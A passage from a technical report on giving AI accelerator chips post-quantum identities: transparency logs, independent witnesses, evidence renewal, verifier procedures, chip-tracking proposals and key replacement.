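An inclusion proof against a dated root shows that the record existed by that date and that nobody has altered it since. The record may be older than the root, but it can't have been created later and backdated, which is the danger in enrolment.

The proof is not evidence that the record is true. If a compromised host got a genuine chip to sign the wrong key in 2027, the log would preserve that mistake. Similarly, Laurie and colleagues say that logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a bad website certificate, but they let the website's owner notice it.

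An inclusion proof also can't show that a chip has no second record elsewhere in the log. The tree lists entries in order of arrival, so someone, called a monitor, has to read all of them to find a duplicate. A chip's owner is the natural monitor for its own fleet and could search each night's new entries for unexpected records under its device IDs.

A log also has to filter submissions, or anyone could fill it with junk entries. Certificate logs accept only certificates that chain back to an authority on an approved list. An enrolment log could similarly require a classical certificate chain from a known manufacturer. That filter would fail on the forgery date, because an attacker could then forge valid chains for a million chips that don't exist.

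Certificate logs often return a signed promise to add an entry later, because website operators want their certificates immediately. An enroller can wait, so it should get an inclusion proof before it counts a chip as enrolled. A signed promise is of little use if the log fails before adding the entry.

### Dishonest operators and independent witnesses

A log's operator chooses the date on each root and could choose a false one. The operator could also present a split view by keeping two versions of the tree, for example showing a hospital one with a false record for some chip and showing the chip's owner one without it. Each version would pass its own inclusion and consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues concede that because of split views, readers of a certificate log have to treat the operator as a trusted third party.

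Independent witnesses can remove most of the need for that trust. A witness is an outside organisation that records the latest root it has seen from a log and signs a new one only if the log has added entries without changing or removing earlier ones. In *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log sends the size of the last tree the witness signed, a consistency proof, and a checkpoint containing the new root and tree size, signed by the log. The witness checks the signature, confirms that the old size matches its own record, and verifies the proof. It saves the new checkpoint before replying, because two simultaneous requests might otherwise lead it to sign a larger tree and then go back to a smaller one.

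The witness's signature, or cosignature, includes the time. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines it as a statement that, as of that time, this was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen from the log. Niels Möller interpreted it similarly on the Sigsum mailing list. The cosignature therefore gives every record in the tree a date that the log's operator didn't choose. The witness does not read the records, so its cosignature covers only the tree's history.

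Verifiers need enough cosignatures that an operator can't find separate groups of witnesses for two versions. If there are n witnesses and a verifier requires q of them, then at least

2q − n

witnesses must have signed both versions for a split view to succeed. With five witnesses and a requirement of four, three would have to cheat. With a requirement of three, one would be enough. A higher requirement makes the log easier to interrupt, since two broken servers would stop a log that needs four signatures out of five, but enrolment can wait a day for repairs.

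Sigsum (2022), an open-source logging project, designed its system to stay secure even if an attacker controls the log, its signing key and some of the witnesses. It relies on the operator only to be available when someone wants to add an entry. The general witness protocol still lets an operator show monitors an old tree, without the latest entries, while verifiers see the current one. According to the protocol, monitors may need more cosignatures than verifiers do, but it does not yet define a mechanism for this. Until it does, an owner should check that its monitor's copy of the log reaches the size given in the checkpoints its customers receive.

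### Signatures on the log itself

A transparency log and its witnesses do not protect enrolment records if they sign with classical keys. In 2033, a forger who had recovered the keys of the log and every witness could copy a real log of a million records, insert a false one in the middle, recompute the hashes, and sign the new root with a 2028 date. A verifier who had not kept the real root could not tell the forged log from the real one.

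transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, from a Google team that builds log software, describes this danger and another one. A forged checkpoint that conflicted with the real log would make an honest operator look dishonest, and users might have to abandon the log. The hashes themselves remain safe. The team has added ML-DSA signatures to Tessera, its software for running logs, and its test witnesses already return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends that version for all new deployments.

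That specification lets an ML-DSA cosignature cover only part of a tree, which saves space in other uses, but the time field must be zero if that part doesn't start at the first entry. Enrolment needs the date, so an enrolment log should use cosignatures that cover the whole tree.

The closest existing plan to a dated enrolment log comes from Sigstore, a project whose tools sign and check open-source software. In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, Hayden-IO proposed that Sigstore's log sign each checkpoint with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65, while the entries keep their small classical signatures. If an attack on classical signatures became known, users could still trust the entries before a chosen position in the log, provided the checkpoint's ML-DSA signature was valid. Sigstore (2025) has said it will adopt post-quantum algorithms in its services when well-tested versions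 exist in its programming language.

In *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (2026), Kevin Conner of Red Hat describes a transparency log he built with post-quantum signatures. The average entry grew from 1.7 KB to 6.4 KB because his log adds an ML-DSA-87 signature to every entry as well as to each checkpoint. An enrolment log could avoid most of this growth by signing only the checkpoints. Conner also warns that such a log detects forged certificates but does not prevent them. This is less of a problem for enrolment than for software signing, because a registry can stop accepting classical signatures once they can be forged, whereas software developers will still be producing new signatures.

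With ML-DSA-44 signatures from the log and three witnesses, a complete proof for one chip is about 10 KB. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes of that. All the records under one checkpoint share its signatures, so an owner can store those signatures once.

A log signs perhaps once a night and runs on an ordinary server, so it can also use SLH-DSA, despite its slow signing. One SLH-DSA-256s signature adds about 30 KB per checkpoint, however many chips the checkpoint covers. Given the doubts about lattice-based signatures, adding one is worthwhile for a record that has to last into the 2040s.

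An operator can also publish the root so widely that nobody could replace every copy. A SHA-256 root is 64 characters in hexadecimal, short enough for a newspaper notice, a company's annual report or the release notes of a popular program. Libraries and archives keep dated copies of such publications. The date then depends only on the hash function and those copies, not on any signature. The company with 400,000 accelerators would produce about 211 roots during its rollout, totaling less than 7 KB. It should keep all of them, because the final root covers every record but only the earlier roots show that the first chips enrolled months before the last.

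### Who should run the registry

The same records could go into a manufacturer's private database, a government registry, a public log, or a public log of only their hashes. These options differ in whom a verifier has to trust, what they reveal about an owner's fleet, and what happens if the operator shuts down.

| Registry | Whom a verifier trusts for the date | What it reveals about a fleet | If the operator closes |
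|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's private registry | The manufacturer | Nothing to the public | Records may disappear unless owners have copies |
| Government registry | The government | Number of chips, and perhaps their location, to officials | Probably outlasts most companies |
| Public log of full records | Enough of the witnesses | Device IDs, firmware and dates to everyone | Anyone can keep a full copy |
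| Public log of hashes | Enough of the witnesses | Number and dates of entries to everyone | Anyone can keep the hashes, but owners must keep the records |

A manufacturer's private registry is the easiest to start because the manufacturer knows which device keys are genuine and can enrol every customer's chips in the same way. But the manufacturer could backdate an entry without outsiders knowing. Customers who already rely on its firmware may accept that risk, but a private registry is unsuitable for those who want to audit the manufacturer.

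Governments have more reason than companies to keep a register for thirty years, and can require owners to take part. But a hospital may not trust a date recorded by a foreign government, and a cloud company may not want officials to have a list of its data centres. The operator of either a private or a government registry can build a Merkle tree over its records and submit only the root to a public log each night. This stops the operator from backdating later additions and reveals almost nothing about the fleet.

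Publishing full records in a public log gives outsiders the most evidence, but it also reveals the most about the chips' owners. The enrolment record has no location field, but 1,900 new entries a night from one company would show that it was enrolling a large fleet and how quickly. The measurements in the records would also show which chips were running old firmware on the day they enrolled.

Hashing the entries hides these details. The nonce in each record is random, so nobody can guess a record and test the guess against the log. An owner later shows the full record to a verifier, who hashes it and checks the inclusion proof. The number of entries is still visible, but an owner can hide it by submitting one root for each night's batch. For a batch of 1,900 chips, this adds 11 hashes, or 352 bytes, to each proof. The verifier can infer from the number of hashes that the batch held between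 1,025 and 2,048 records, unless the owner pads it with dummy entries.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for websites. The authority that issues certificates keeps a log of them, with a hash in place of each public key and no signatures, so large post-quantum keys don't swell the log. Google is developing Chrome's quantum-safe certificates on this basis, so software for such logs will probably be widely used and well maintained. The design also lets operators discard long-expired entries, but an enrolment log should keep them, because its oldest entries matter most after the forgery date.

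Logging only hashes has a serious drawback, because monitors can't tell when two records are for the same chip. A sensible compromise is to log the device ID beside the hash of the full record. The device ID is a hash of the factory certificate, so it means nothing to anyone who hasn't seen that certificate, but the owner can search for it and anyone can spot duplicates. If the manufacturer submits the entries for all its customers in one stream, outsiders can see how many chips have enrolled in total but not who owns them. This arrangement, with independent witnesses, is the best default for commercial chips. A military owner that can't reveal even device IDs could keep a private registry and log only its nightly roots.

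### Renewing the evidence

ML-DSA or SHA-256 may weaken before the last enrolled chip retires. Archives of signed documents have long had this problem, and *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) standardised a solution in which the archive obtains a new timestamp covering the old evidence before an algorithm becomes unsafe. The required coverage of the new timestamp depends on which algorithm is weakening.

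If a signature algorithm is weakening, the archive hashes the old timestamp and has an authority sign the result with a stronger algorithm. This is timestamp renewal. It doesn't involve the original records, because the hashes that connect them to the old timestamp are still sound. If the tree's hash function is weakening, the archive has to go back to the records and compute new leaves with a new function H′:

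new leaf = H′( H′( record ) || H′( all earlier timestamps ) )

It then builds a new tree from these leaves and gets a timestamp for the root, a process called hash-tree renewal. A chip that enrolled in 2027 might go through both.

| Year | Event | What the archive timestamps | Needs the original records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Chip enrols | Root of a SHA-256 tree, signed with ML-DSA | Yes |
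| 2034 | ML-DSA looks weak | The 2027 timestamp, signed with SLH-DSA | No |
| 2041 | SHA-256 looks weak | Records and both timestamps, under a new hash function | Yes |

A verifier in 2045 would start with the most recent timestamp, which must still be secure, and work back. Each earlier timestamp can be trusted only if its algorithms were still secure when the next one was made. If the archive skipped the 2034 renewal and renewed in 2036, after someone had broken ML-DSA, the renewal would be useless because the archive might be renewing a forgery.

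The last row is a problem for a log of hashes because its operator has no original records to hash again. Every owner would have to supply its own. Owners who choose such a log should keep at least two copies of their full records and agree in advance who will handle a renewal.

Because an archive may learn of a break too late, Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two evidence records with different hash functions and different timestamp authorities, which should use different signature algorithms. This is good advice for enrolment, where the date when forgery becomes possible may be secret. One record could use SHA-256 and ML-DSA, and the other SHA-512 and SLH-DSA. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, already has functions for both kinds of renewal, documented in *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

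### Three ways to migrate an existing log

Many manufacturers and cloud companies have years of records with only classical signatures. Kao, of the software company Codebat Technologies, compares three ways to protect such archives. New records can have both a classical and a post-quantum signature, as enrolment records do. For old records, a trusted service can add a post-quantum signature to each one, or build Merkle trees over large batches and sign only the roots.

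Batching greatly reduces signing time and signature storage. In Kao's example, 100 million records in batches of 4,096 give 24,415 roots. At 5,000 ML-DSA-65 signatures a second, one processor core could sign all the roots in under five seconds, though hashing the records would take longer. The signatures would occupy about 81 MB. Signing every record individually at the same rate would take about five and a half hours and produce about 331 GB of signatures. Individual signatures are simpler to manage because each record carries its own evidence and needs no path of 12 hashes to a root. Kao suggests using them for recent, high-value records and batches for old archives.

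Neither method can repair a log that somebody has already altered. Whoever signs the old records must be honest, and the records must be intact when they are signed, so both methods, like enrolment, must be carried out before the forgery date.

A manufacturer could apply the batch method now to the list of device keys it certified at the factory. A million 48-byte device IDs take only 48 MB. A dated post-quantum signature over that list would later expose certificates for chips that never existed. It wouldn't protect a real chip that missed enrolment, since a forger could compute that chip's private key and use its genuine entry.

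Kao also proves that, for records with post-quantum signatures, a quantum attacker who forges a record must either forge a signature or find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. Another proof covers hash chains, in which each hash includes the one before it, and shows that two different logs can't end in the same hash unless the attacker finds a collision. Kao leaves the extension to Merkle trees as an open problem. The proof doesn't stop a dishonest operator from keeping two versions of a log and publishing a different final hash for each, so witnesses still have to compare the hashes.

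### Mirrors and a frozen log

Every log needs mirrors, which are complete copies on other organisations' computers. A witness stores only the latest root, so if the operator lost its data, the witnesses could confirm that a record was genuine but couldn't restore it or supply its inclusion proof. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* lets a witness also guarantee that it has copied the whole log up to the size it signed. At least one mirror of an enrolment log should belong to somebody who would survive the manufacturer's bankruptcy, such as a national archive or a group of large customers.

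At some point the registry will stop accepting new records that rest on classical evidence. Laurie and colleagues describe how to freeze a log. The operator announces the closure, refuses new submissions, adds any that are pending and signs a final checkpoint. It can then destroy the log's private key so that nobody can steal it, and keep serving the entries. If the key is an elliptic-curve key, a quantum computer could still derive it from the public key, so the final checkpoint also needs a post-quantum signature.

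Freezing also fixes the root, so a software company can build it into the verifier program. A chip's proof then needs no signatures from the log or the witnesses. With a million chips in the tree, each proof shrinks from about 10 KB to 640 bytes. Benjamin and colleagues shorten website certificates in the same way, by sending browsers selected parts of the tree in advance. The verifier program must reach its users by a route that a forger can't tamper with.

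The frozen log can't record later changes, such as a chip replacing its ML-DSA key. Those changes belong in a second log that stays open and accepts only entries signed with post-quantum keys from the first.

### Committing to the next key in advance

KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), a system for managing digital identities, handles later key changes with a method called pre-rotation. Daniel Hardman presents it as a defence against a surprise quantum attack. When someone creates an identity, they publish their current public key K0 together with a hash of the next one:

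first entry = ( K0, H( K1 ) )

The owner publishes a hash of the next public key, K1, but keeps K1 itself secret. An attacker with a quantum computer could compute the private half of the current key, K0, and forge messages, but can't attack K1 because only its hash is public. On noticing a forgery, the owner publishes an entry containing K1 and the hash of a further key, K2, signed with K1's private key. The attacker can't produce such an entry, and anyone can verify the owner's by hashing K1 and checking that the result matches the hash published earlier.

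KERI keeps a separate chain of entries for each identity and doesn't need a shared log. Owners can store the chain anywhere, even on a USB drive, so it reveals nothing about the size of a fleet. Readers still depend on witnesses to see the latest entry, and owners depend on a monitoring program, which Hardman calls a watcher, to detect forgeries.

Pre-rotation can't protect the classical device keys already in chips, because their public halves are in certificates and their makers published no commitment to a successor. It could help with the chip's backup key, since the enrolment record would hold a 32-byte hash of that key instead of the 30 KB needed for an SLH-DSA-256s key and its proof of possession. However, the chip couldn't prove possession without revealing the key, so a fault in the backup might go unnoticed until the owner needed it. An SLH-DSA public key is also safe to reveal,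 so enrolling it openly is better where space allows.

The hash is more useful for a small controller with no room for a second signature program. The controller could use it to commit to a second ML-DSA key. An attacker who later broke ML-DSA could forge signatures under the first key but could not attack the second until the chip revealed it. On revealing the second key, the chip could use it to sign one last message naming a replacement key of a different type. The attacker could start on the second key as soon as it appeared, so the owner would have to get the message into a witnessed log before the attacker could produce a rival one.

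## Checking an enrolled chip once classical signatures can be forged

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a rented H100 in 2035, when anyone with a large quantum computer can forge the chip's classical signatures. The chip enrolled a post-quantum key in 2027. The hospital's verifier has to establish that the device answering it is the chip NVIDIA certified at the factory, and a classical signature made in 2035 can't prove that.

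### The verifier's procedure

The verifier needs a cut-off date, after which it no longer accepts a classical signature as evidence. The cut-off should come before the forgery date, which the verifier may have to guess. The check then has six steps:

1. Find the chip's enrolment record, using its device ID.
2. Check that the transparency log included the record before the cut-off.
3. Check the record's classical signature, certificates and firmware measurements as they stood on that date.
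4. Send the chip a new nonce and ask for an attestation signed with its post-quantum key.
5. Verify that signature with the public key in the record, and compare the reported firmware with the current list of approved releases.
6. Check that nobody has revoked the post-quantum key.

Step 3 is meaningful only after step 2, because a signature forged in 2035 would verify as easily as a real one.

Judging old evidence as of the date it was made is an established practice. ETSI, a European standards body, includes a step called past certificate validation in its standard for checking long-lived signatures (ETSI, 2018). For example, a factory certificate that expired in 2031 can still support a signature made in 2027.

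The dated record must include everything that step 3 needs. ETSI's *Disposition of Comments EN 319102 1v0120* (2015) notes that a timestamp on a signature covers only the signature value, so it can't prove the certificate's revocation status. The enroller should therefore log the certificates along with the manufacturer's answer about revocation from the same day, because by 2035 a forger could sign a false answer and backdate it.

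Gaps of this kind can go unnoticed for years. In practice, Estonia's digital signature scheme did not establish when someone signed a document or confirm that the certificate was valid at that time, although many people believed the signatures reliably proved the time of signing (Mets and Parsovs, 2019, *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*). An owner can look for similar gaps by giving an outside auditor a few stored records in 2027 and asking for a complete check without using the manufacturer's servers.

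Revocations announced after enrolment need two dates: the date of the revocation and the date of the suspected compromise. If NVIDIA revokes all its classical certificates in 2031 because they have become forgeable, enrolment records from 2027 are still good. But if it discovers in 2031 that one chip's key leaked in 2026, that chip's 2027 record is suspect. Standard revocation lists have an optional field for the second date, which manufacturers should fill in.

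The first three steps concern the past, so a verifier can do them once per chip and save the result with the record's date. Routine checks then need only the new attestation and a recent revocation list.

The verifier should distinguish an unidentified chip from a rejected one. A chip with no usable record may be genuine, but one that fails to sign with its recorded key, or signs with a revoked key, needs investigating. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned.

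### Five premises

If the chip passes, the verifier concludes that the device answering is the one the manufacturer certified. This conclusion depends on five premises, and a false premise may affect a single chip or the whole fleet.

| Premise | What fails if it is false | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| The record predates the forgery date | A forger may have written the record | Potentially all those enrolled since forgery began |
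| Only that chip held its classical key at the time | Someone with a copy may have enrolled their own key | One chip, or everything from one factory |
| The chip generated the new key itself | Another machine may hold the new key | One chip, or all that ran faulty enrolment firmware |
| The new private key has not left the chip since | A copy elsewhere can answer as the chip | Usually one |
| The hash function and post-quantum signature are still secure | A forger can imitate the chip or replace its record | All |

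If a verifier thinks each premise has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5%. Some premises are easier to check than others.

Witnesses can establish a record's date without the verifier having to trust the log's operator. But the date when classical signatures first became forgeable may remain secret, so the verifier can never be certain that a record came before it.

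Outsiders have only the manufacturer's word that it destroyed all other copies of a chip's classical key. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from some Intel server platforms by tapping the memory bus, which requires physical access. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract keys from GPUs too. A copied key is harmful only if its holder used it to enrol before the cut-off, so a copy that surfaces in 2032 does no harm if the genuine chip has enrolled and the log contains no rival record.

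The record is evidence that the chip generated its own key only if the enrolment release identified by the record's measurements worked correctly. If a researcher discovers in 2031 that release 1.2 let the host supply the key, verifiers can search the records for that release and distrust only the chips that ran it. The manufacturer should publish the source code before the rollout, so that flaws can be found while owners can still repeat a faulty enrolment.

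The hardest premise to confirm is that the new key has stayed in the chip, because the record contains nothing about the years since enrolment. A thief might read the seed by opening the chip, or by loading forged firmware or an old release with a known flaw. A copied key still produces valid signatures, so verifiers have to look for other signs, such as the same key being used in two data centres at once. The chip could also include a count of its resets in each attestation. If the count fell from 812 to 640, the verifier would have reason to suspect a copy.

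The algorithms are easier to monitor because researchers study them in public, but somebody could still break one in secret. If ML-DSA failed, the verifier would have to switch to the backup SLH-DSA key. A broken hash function would do less damage at first, because a forger replacing an old record needs a second input that matches a hash already in the log. A collision in which the attacker chooses both inputs would help only someone who had prepared a pair of records before enrolling. So the archive would probably have time to renew its evidence when the first collisions appeared.

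### Moving the cut-off back

A verifier may learn years later that forgery began earlier than it assumed. Suppose three chips enrolled on 18 November 2027, 14 September 2028 and 5 May 2029, and the verifier set its cut-off at the end of 2029. In 2032, a trial reveals that a criminal group was forging elliptic-curve signatures by October 2028. Nobody knows when the forgery started, so the verifier moves its cut-off back to 1 July 2028.

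| Chip | Enrolled | Original cut-off, end of 2029 | New cut-off, 1 July 2028 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 November 2027 | Usable | Usable | None needed |
| B | 14 September 2028 | Usable | In doubt | Hardware fingerprint logged in February 2028 |
| C | 5 May 2029 | Usable | In doubt | None, and the present owner bought it second-hand |

The classical signatures on B's and C's records can't settle the matter. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for Ethereum accounts. Suppose two parties hold the same classical key and each submits a new key. The evidence would look the same if the owner and the forger swapped places, so any rule based on that evidence makes the same choice in both cases. In at least one of them, it fails with probability at least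 one half.

Evidence other than the signature could still justify trusting B's enrolment. An inspector can connect directly to the chip and test whether it can sign with the recorded key. If it can, nobody has registered a different key in place of the chip's own. The device could still be a counterfeit whose maker forged the enrolment in September 2028. The February fingerprint, a set of measurements of the chip's physical quirks, predates the new cut-off, so a match would make a counterfeit unlikely. An ordinary attestation from February would not be enough, because it would prove that the real chip existed then but would not connect that chip to the new key.

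C's owner has no such evidence. It could ask the previous owner for inspection reports or the manufacturer for help, but otherwise C becomes unidentified.

The answer also depends on who is checking. The cloud company that enrolled B can keep accepting it if the company did so over a direct connection and kept trustworthy records, but the hospital would still need independent evidence.

A verifier might accept some doubt for less sensitive work. At an hour per key, one quantum computer could have broken about 1,800 device keys between 1 July 2028 and B's enrolment, and about 7,400 by the time of C's. If a million chips had enrolled, fewer than 1% of their records could have been forged using that machine. The risk is higher for a valuable chip, because a forger would choose it first, and the estimate doesn't apply if the keys were broken by a mathematical shortcut that runs in seconds.

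The scheme by Jin and colleagues lets owners correct a false enrolment for a year after the cut-off, using a secret that a quantum computer can't compute. If an emergency brings the cut-off forward, the correction period must grow so that no owner's deadline comes earlier. A chip registry could similarly mark B and C as provisional for a year while their owners looked for evidence, but the hospital should stop sending records to B and C immediately.

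A verifier program that relies on a frozen log needs the root from every night of the rollout, not just the final one, to apply a new cut-off.

### What enrolment preserves

The main benefit for chip A is that the verifier in 2035 can treat it as the same device that enrolled in 2027, so its inspection history and repair records still apply.

Enrolment also excludes chips that a forger invents after the cut-off, since they have no earlier record. The blockchain scheme from Marsh and colleagues excludes new accounts in the same way. A fake chip enrolled before the cut-off, perhaps with credentials stolen from a factory, would stay in the registry until somebody found it.

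Old attestations can also remain trustworthy if the owner dated them before classical signatures could be forged. The owner can do this by logging each night's attestations as a batch, as Kao suggests for archives. A hospital that suspects in 2036 that its provider ran vulnerable firmware in 2028 could then check a stored attestation from that year. An undated attestation would prove nothing by then, because it could have been forged.

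Enrolment does not show where a chip is, who owns it or whether somebody has tampered with it since. It also can't show that the firmware reporting the measurements is genuine if an attacker can forge firmware signatures. Enrolment doesn't keep data secret either. If the hospital's connection to the chip still uses elliptic curves to agree on an encryption key, an eavesdropper with a quantum computer could read the records even though the chip's identity was correct. The connection needs a post-quantum method such as ML-KEM, and the chip's attestation has to cover the connection's keys.

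### Chips that nobody enrolled

Some chips won't be enrolled in time because they were switched off. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that chips in transit or in a warehouse can't answer a cryptographic challenge. An owner can at least photograph the sealed boxes, note their serial numbers and log a hash of the file containing these records. This would be weak evidence, but once classical signatures can be forged, it might be the only evidence that the boxes had been in that warehouse since 2028.

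The record describes the chip, so it remains valid when the chip is resold. The seller should hand over the full record, its log proof and any encrypted copy of the seed. A buyer should run the whole check before paying, particularly if the only certificate for the new key came from the seller. If the seller never enrolled the chip, the buyer can still do so until the cut-off.

Other owners will refuse. A military laboratory may not want anyone to count its chips. Owners of smuggled chips have a stronger reason to avoid being counted, and they are unlikely to run firmware that sends a device ID to the manufacturer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

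An unenrolled chip is not evidence of smuggling, since it may have been in storage. An uncooperative owner also has an excuse once classical signatures can be forged. If a classical attestation in 2035 placed a missing chip in a forbidden data centre, the owner could plausibly say that somebody had forged the attestation.

### What tracking proposals assume about owners

Several proposals for tracking AI chips depend on each chip having a reliable identity. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to enforce location limits with 5G signals, adds a chip's location once its identity is established. After the forgery date, if somebody had recovered a chip's classical key, the owner could send the chip abroad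 and leave behind a computer that signs in its place. An enrolled post-quantum key would prevent this unless the owner could also copy that key.

The proposals differ in how much they rely on owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry that requires owners to register their chips and locations with a central regulator, and to update the entry at every sale. It rates this as highly feasible within a year. Avellar and Grunewald are more doubtful about a registry that includes re-exports, because re-exporters and foreign governments would need to cooperate and may not do so everywhere.

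Proposals often present location checks as something an owner would want. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes them as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. It also suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, require notice of ownership transfers. Proof of location benefits honest owners, but a dishonest owner can decline to provide it.

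*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after resale, to reduce noncompliance. It recommends pings backed by physical inspections. This system could flag a chip that stopped responding, though someone would still have to go and look for it.

Manufacturers and governments can also make cooperation a condition of supply. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a product's identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund,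 which supports the bill, owners of offline data centres could use periodic on-site audits instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived.

Enrolment requires less of an owner than any of these schemes, since each chip has to answer only once before the cut-off. Manufacturers could include it in a normal driver release, so that a chip enrols at its next restart unless the owner objects. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million, and the same update could include enrolment. This would enrol the chips of owners who are too busy to do it themselves, but not the chips of owners who never update.

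The people who need enrolment may be unable to carry it out. *SoK* (Chatzigiannis, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a survey of quantum risks to stablecoins, found that the party able to migrate a system is often not the one that loses money if it fails. With chips, only the manufacturer can supply the firmware and only the owner can schedule the downtime, but a forged chip in a hospital would expose the hospital's records. Customers can reduce this mismatch by signing contracts that require enrolment while the classical keys can still be trusted.

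### Enrolling a chip late

After the cut-off, a registry can't accept a chip's classical signature, but it might accept other evidence. An inspector could connect directly to the chip, have it generate a post-quantum key and record that key with the date. This shows that the connected device holds the new key, but the inspector still has to decide whether that device is the chip it appears to be.

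Labels are poor evidence of a chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment already sent abroad. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers first, then confirming them with an attestation from the running chip. Once classical signatures can be forged, that attestation can't confirm the identity of an unenrolled chip, because a well-made imitation could also produce a valid one. A demanding computation would show that the device performs like an H100, but not which H100 it is.

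A hardware fingerprint could supply the missing detail. Tee and Happel ran their test ten times on each GPU for each setting, stored eight results and tried to identify the right GPU from the other two. They succeeded 98.8% of the time, and every time when they used the better match of the two runs. These were small trials, and a fleet of 400,000 chips would contain many more near matches. But an inspector's task is easier, because they only need to compare a chip with the fingerprint recorded for its claimed identity. Owners would have to record that fingerprint before the cut-off, so they should consider adding one to each enrolment record.

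Inspection is also slow. At half an hour per chip, inspecting 400,000 chips would take 200,000 hours, or about a year for 100 people. The owner could instead ship chips to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald propose random requests to deliver particular chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, and a registry could enrol the chips during the same visit. This is practical for a few thousand valuable chips.

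A secret shared with the manufacturer would allow late enrolment at a distance. Suppose the factory put a random 256-bit value K in each chip and kept a copy in a vault. The manufacturer sends a nonce, and the chip replies with its new public key in the same message M as in ordinary enrolment, along with

tag = HMAC( K, M )

The manufacturer computes the tag from its own copy of K and issues a certificate if it matches the chip's tag. A quantum computer doesn't help a forger much, because K is a symmetric key. The result of Jin and colleagues explains why this works when a classical signature fails: the real chip holds a secret the forger can't compute, and an earlier record connects that secret to the chip. The manufacturer should log a hash of its whole list of secrets before the forgery date, so that it can't add invented chips later.

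The main drawback is the vault, which holds a copy of each chip's secret. The manufacturer, or a thief who copied the vault, could use those secrets to imitate the chips. Only the manufacturer can check the tag, so everyone else has to trust the certificate. Intel has described keeping a copy of such a secret, called the root provisioning key, for processors with its SGX security feature. Whether NVIDIA kept a shared secret for each H100 is not public. A manufacturer that kept none can't create one for a chip that is already out of reach.

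Some chips derive their classical key from a deeper secret, which could serve the same purpose without a vault. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, an Ethereum user proves that they hold the seed behind their key without revealing it. Producing the proof takes a laptop nearly two minutes and 31 GB of memory, far more than a chip's security processor has. A chip could instead reveal its deeper secret S once, after logging

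c = H( S || new public key )

Anyone could then derive the classical key from S and compare it with the factory certificate. A forger would learn S too late to log an earlier value. Before revealing S, the chip would have to confirm that c was in the log. Otherwise, a malicious host could take S and log its own key first. On a chip with DICE, the manufacturer would also have to install this function in advance, because changing the early firmware changes the secret. Few chips already in service are likely to qualify.

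If none of this is possible, the registry should treat the chip as unidentified. The owner can still use it for work that doesn't depend on attestation, and can give it a new post-quantum identity that starts on the day of registration. A verifier could use that identity to recognise the device later, but not to tell whether it came from NVIDIA.

### Replacing, losing and revoking keys

An enrolled chip can replace its post-quantum key without using the classical one. It generates a new key and puts together a message:

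N = label || device ID || sequence number || hash of the previous entry || new public key

The chip signs N with the old post-quantum key to authorise the change and with the new key to prove that it holds that key. The registry puts the message and both signatures in the log that stays open after the cut-off. A verifier starts with the original record and follows each replacement to the current key. The sequence number and hash prevent anyone from replaying or reordering entries. Jin and colleagues use a similar method for Ethereum accounts, which also includes a proof of possession.

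Two different replacements for the same key would mean that somebody had copied the old key or that the chip had malfunctioned. Jin and colleagues exclude any Ethereum server that has two conflicting registrations, because an attacker who controls the order of messages could exploit a rule that favoured either the first or the last. A chip registry should likewise suspend a chip with conflicting replacements until somebody inspects it. An outsider couldn't cause a suspension by submitting junk, since the registry would count only replacements signed with the old key.

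The registry should replace the backup SLH-DSA key only if the request is signed with the current backup key. If the everyday ML-DSA key were enough, a thief who had it could replace the backup too, and the owner would lose both. A request signed with the backup key should also override a change signed with the ML-DSA key.

A lost key is harder to replace than an outdated one, because the chip can't use it to sign the new key. A backup key may not help, since both keys can come from the same stored seed and be lost together. If the owner kept an encrypted copy of the seed, the chip can load it and keep using the same keys. Before the cut-off, the chip can also enrol again with its classical key. After the cut-off, an owner without a copy of the seed needs an inspection or a shared secret, or has to accept a new identity for the chip.

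Repairs will make such losses routine. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the company with 400,000 accelerators would replace about 1,800 a year. A replacement GPU is a different chip and needs its own record, even if it goes into the same server under the same asset number. If the workshop keeps the GPU but changes the board, it may throw away the memory that held the seed. The owner should save the encrypted seed before sending a board away and test the key when the GPU comes back.

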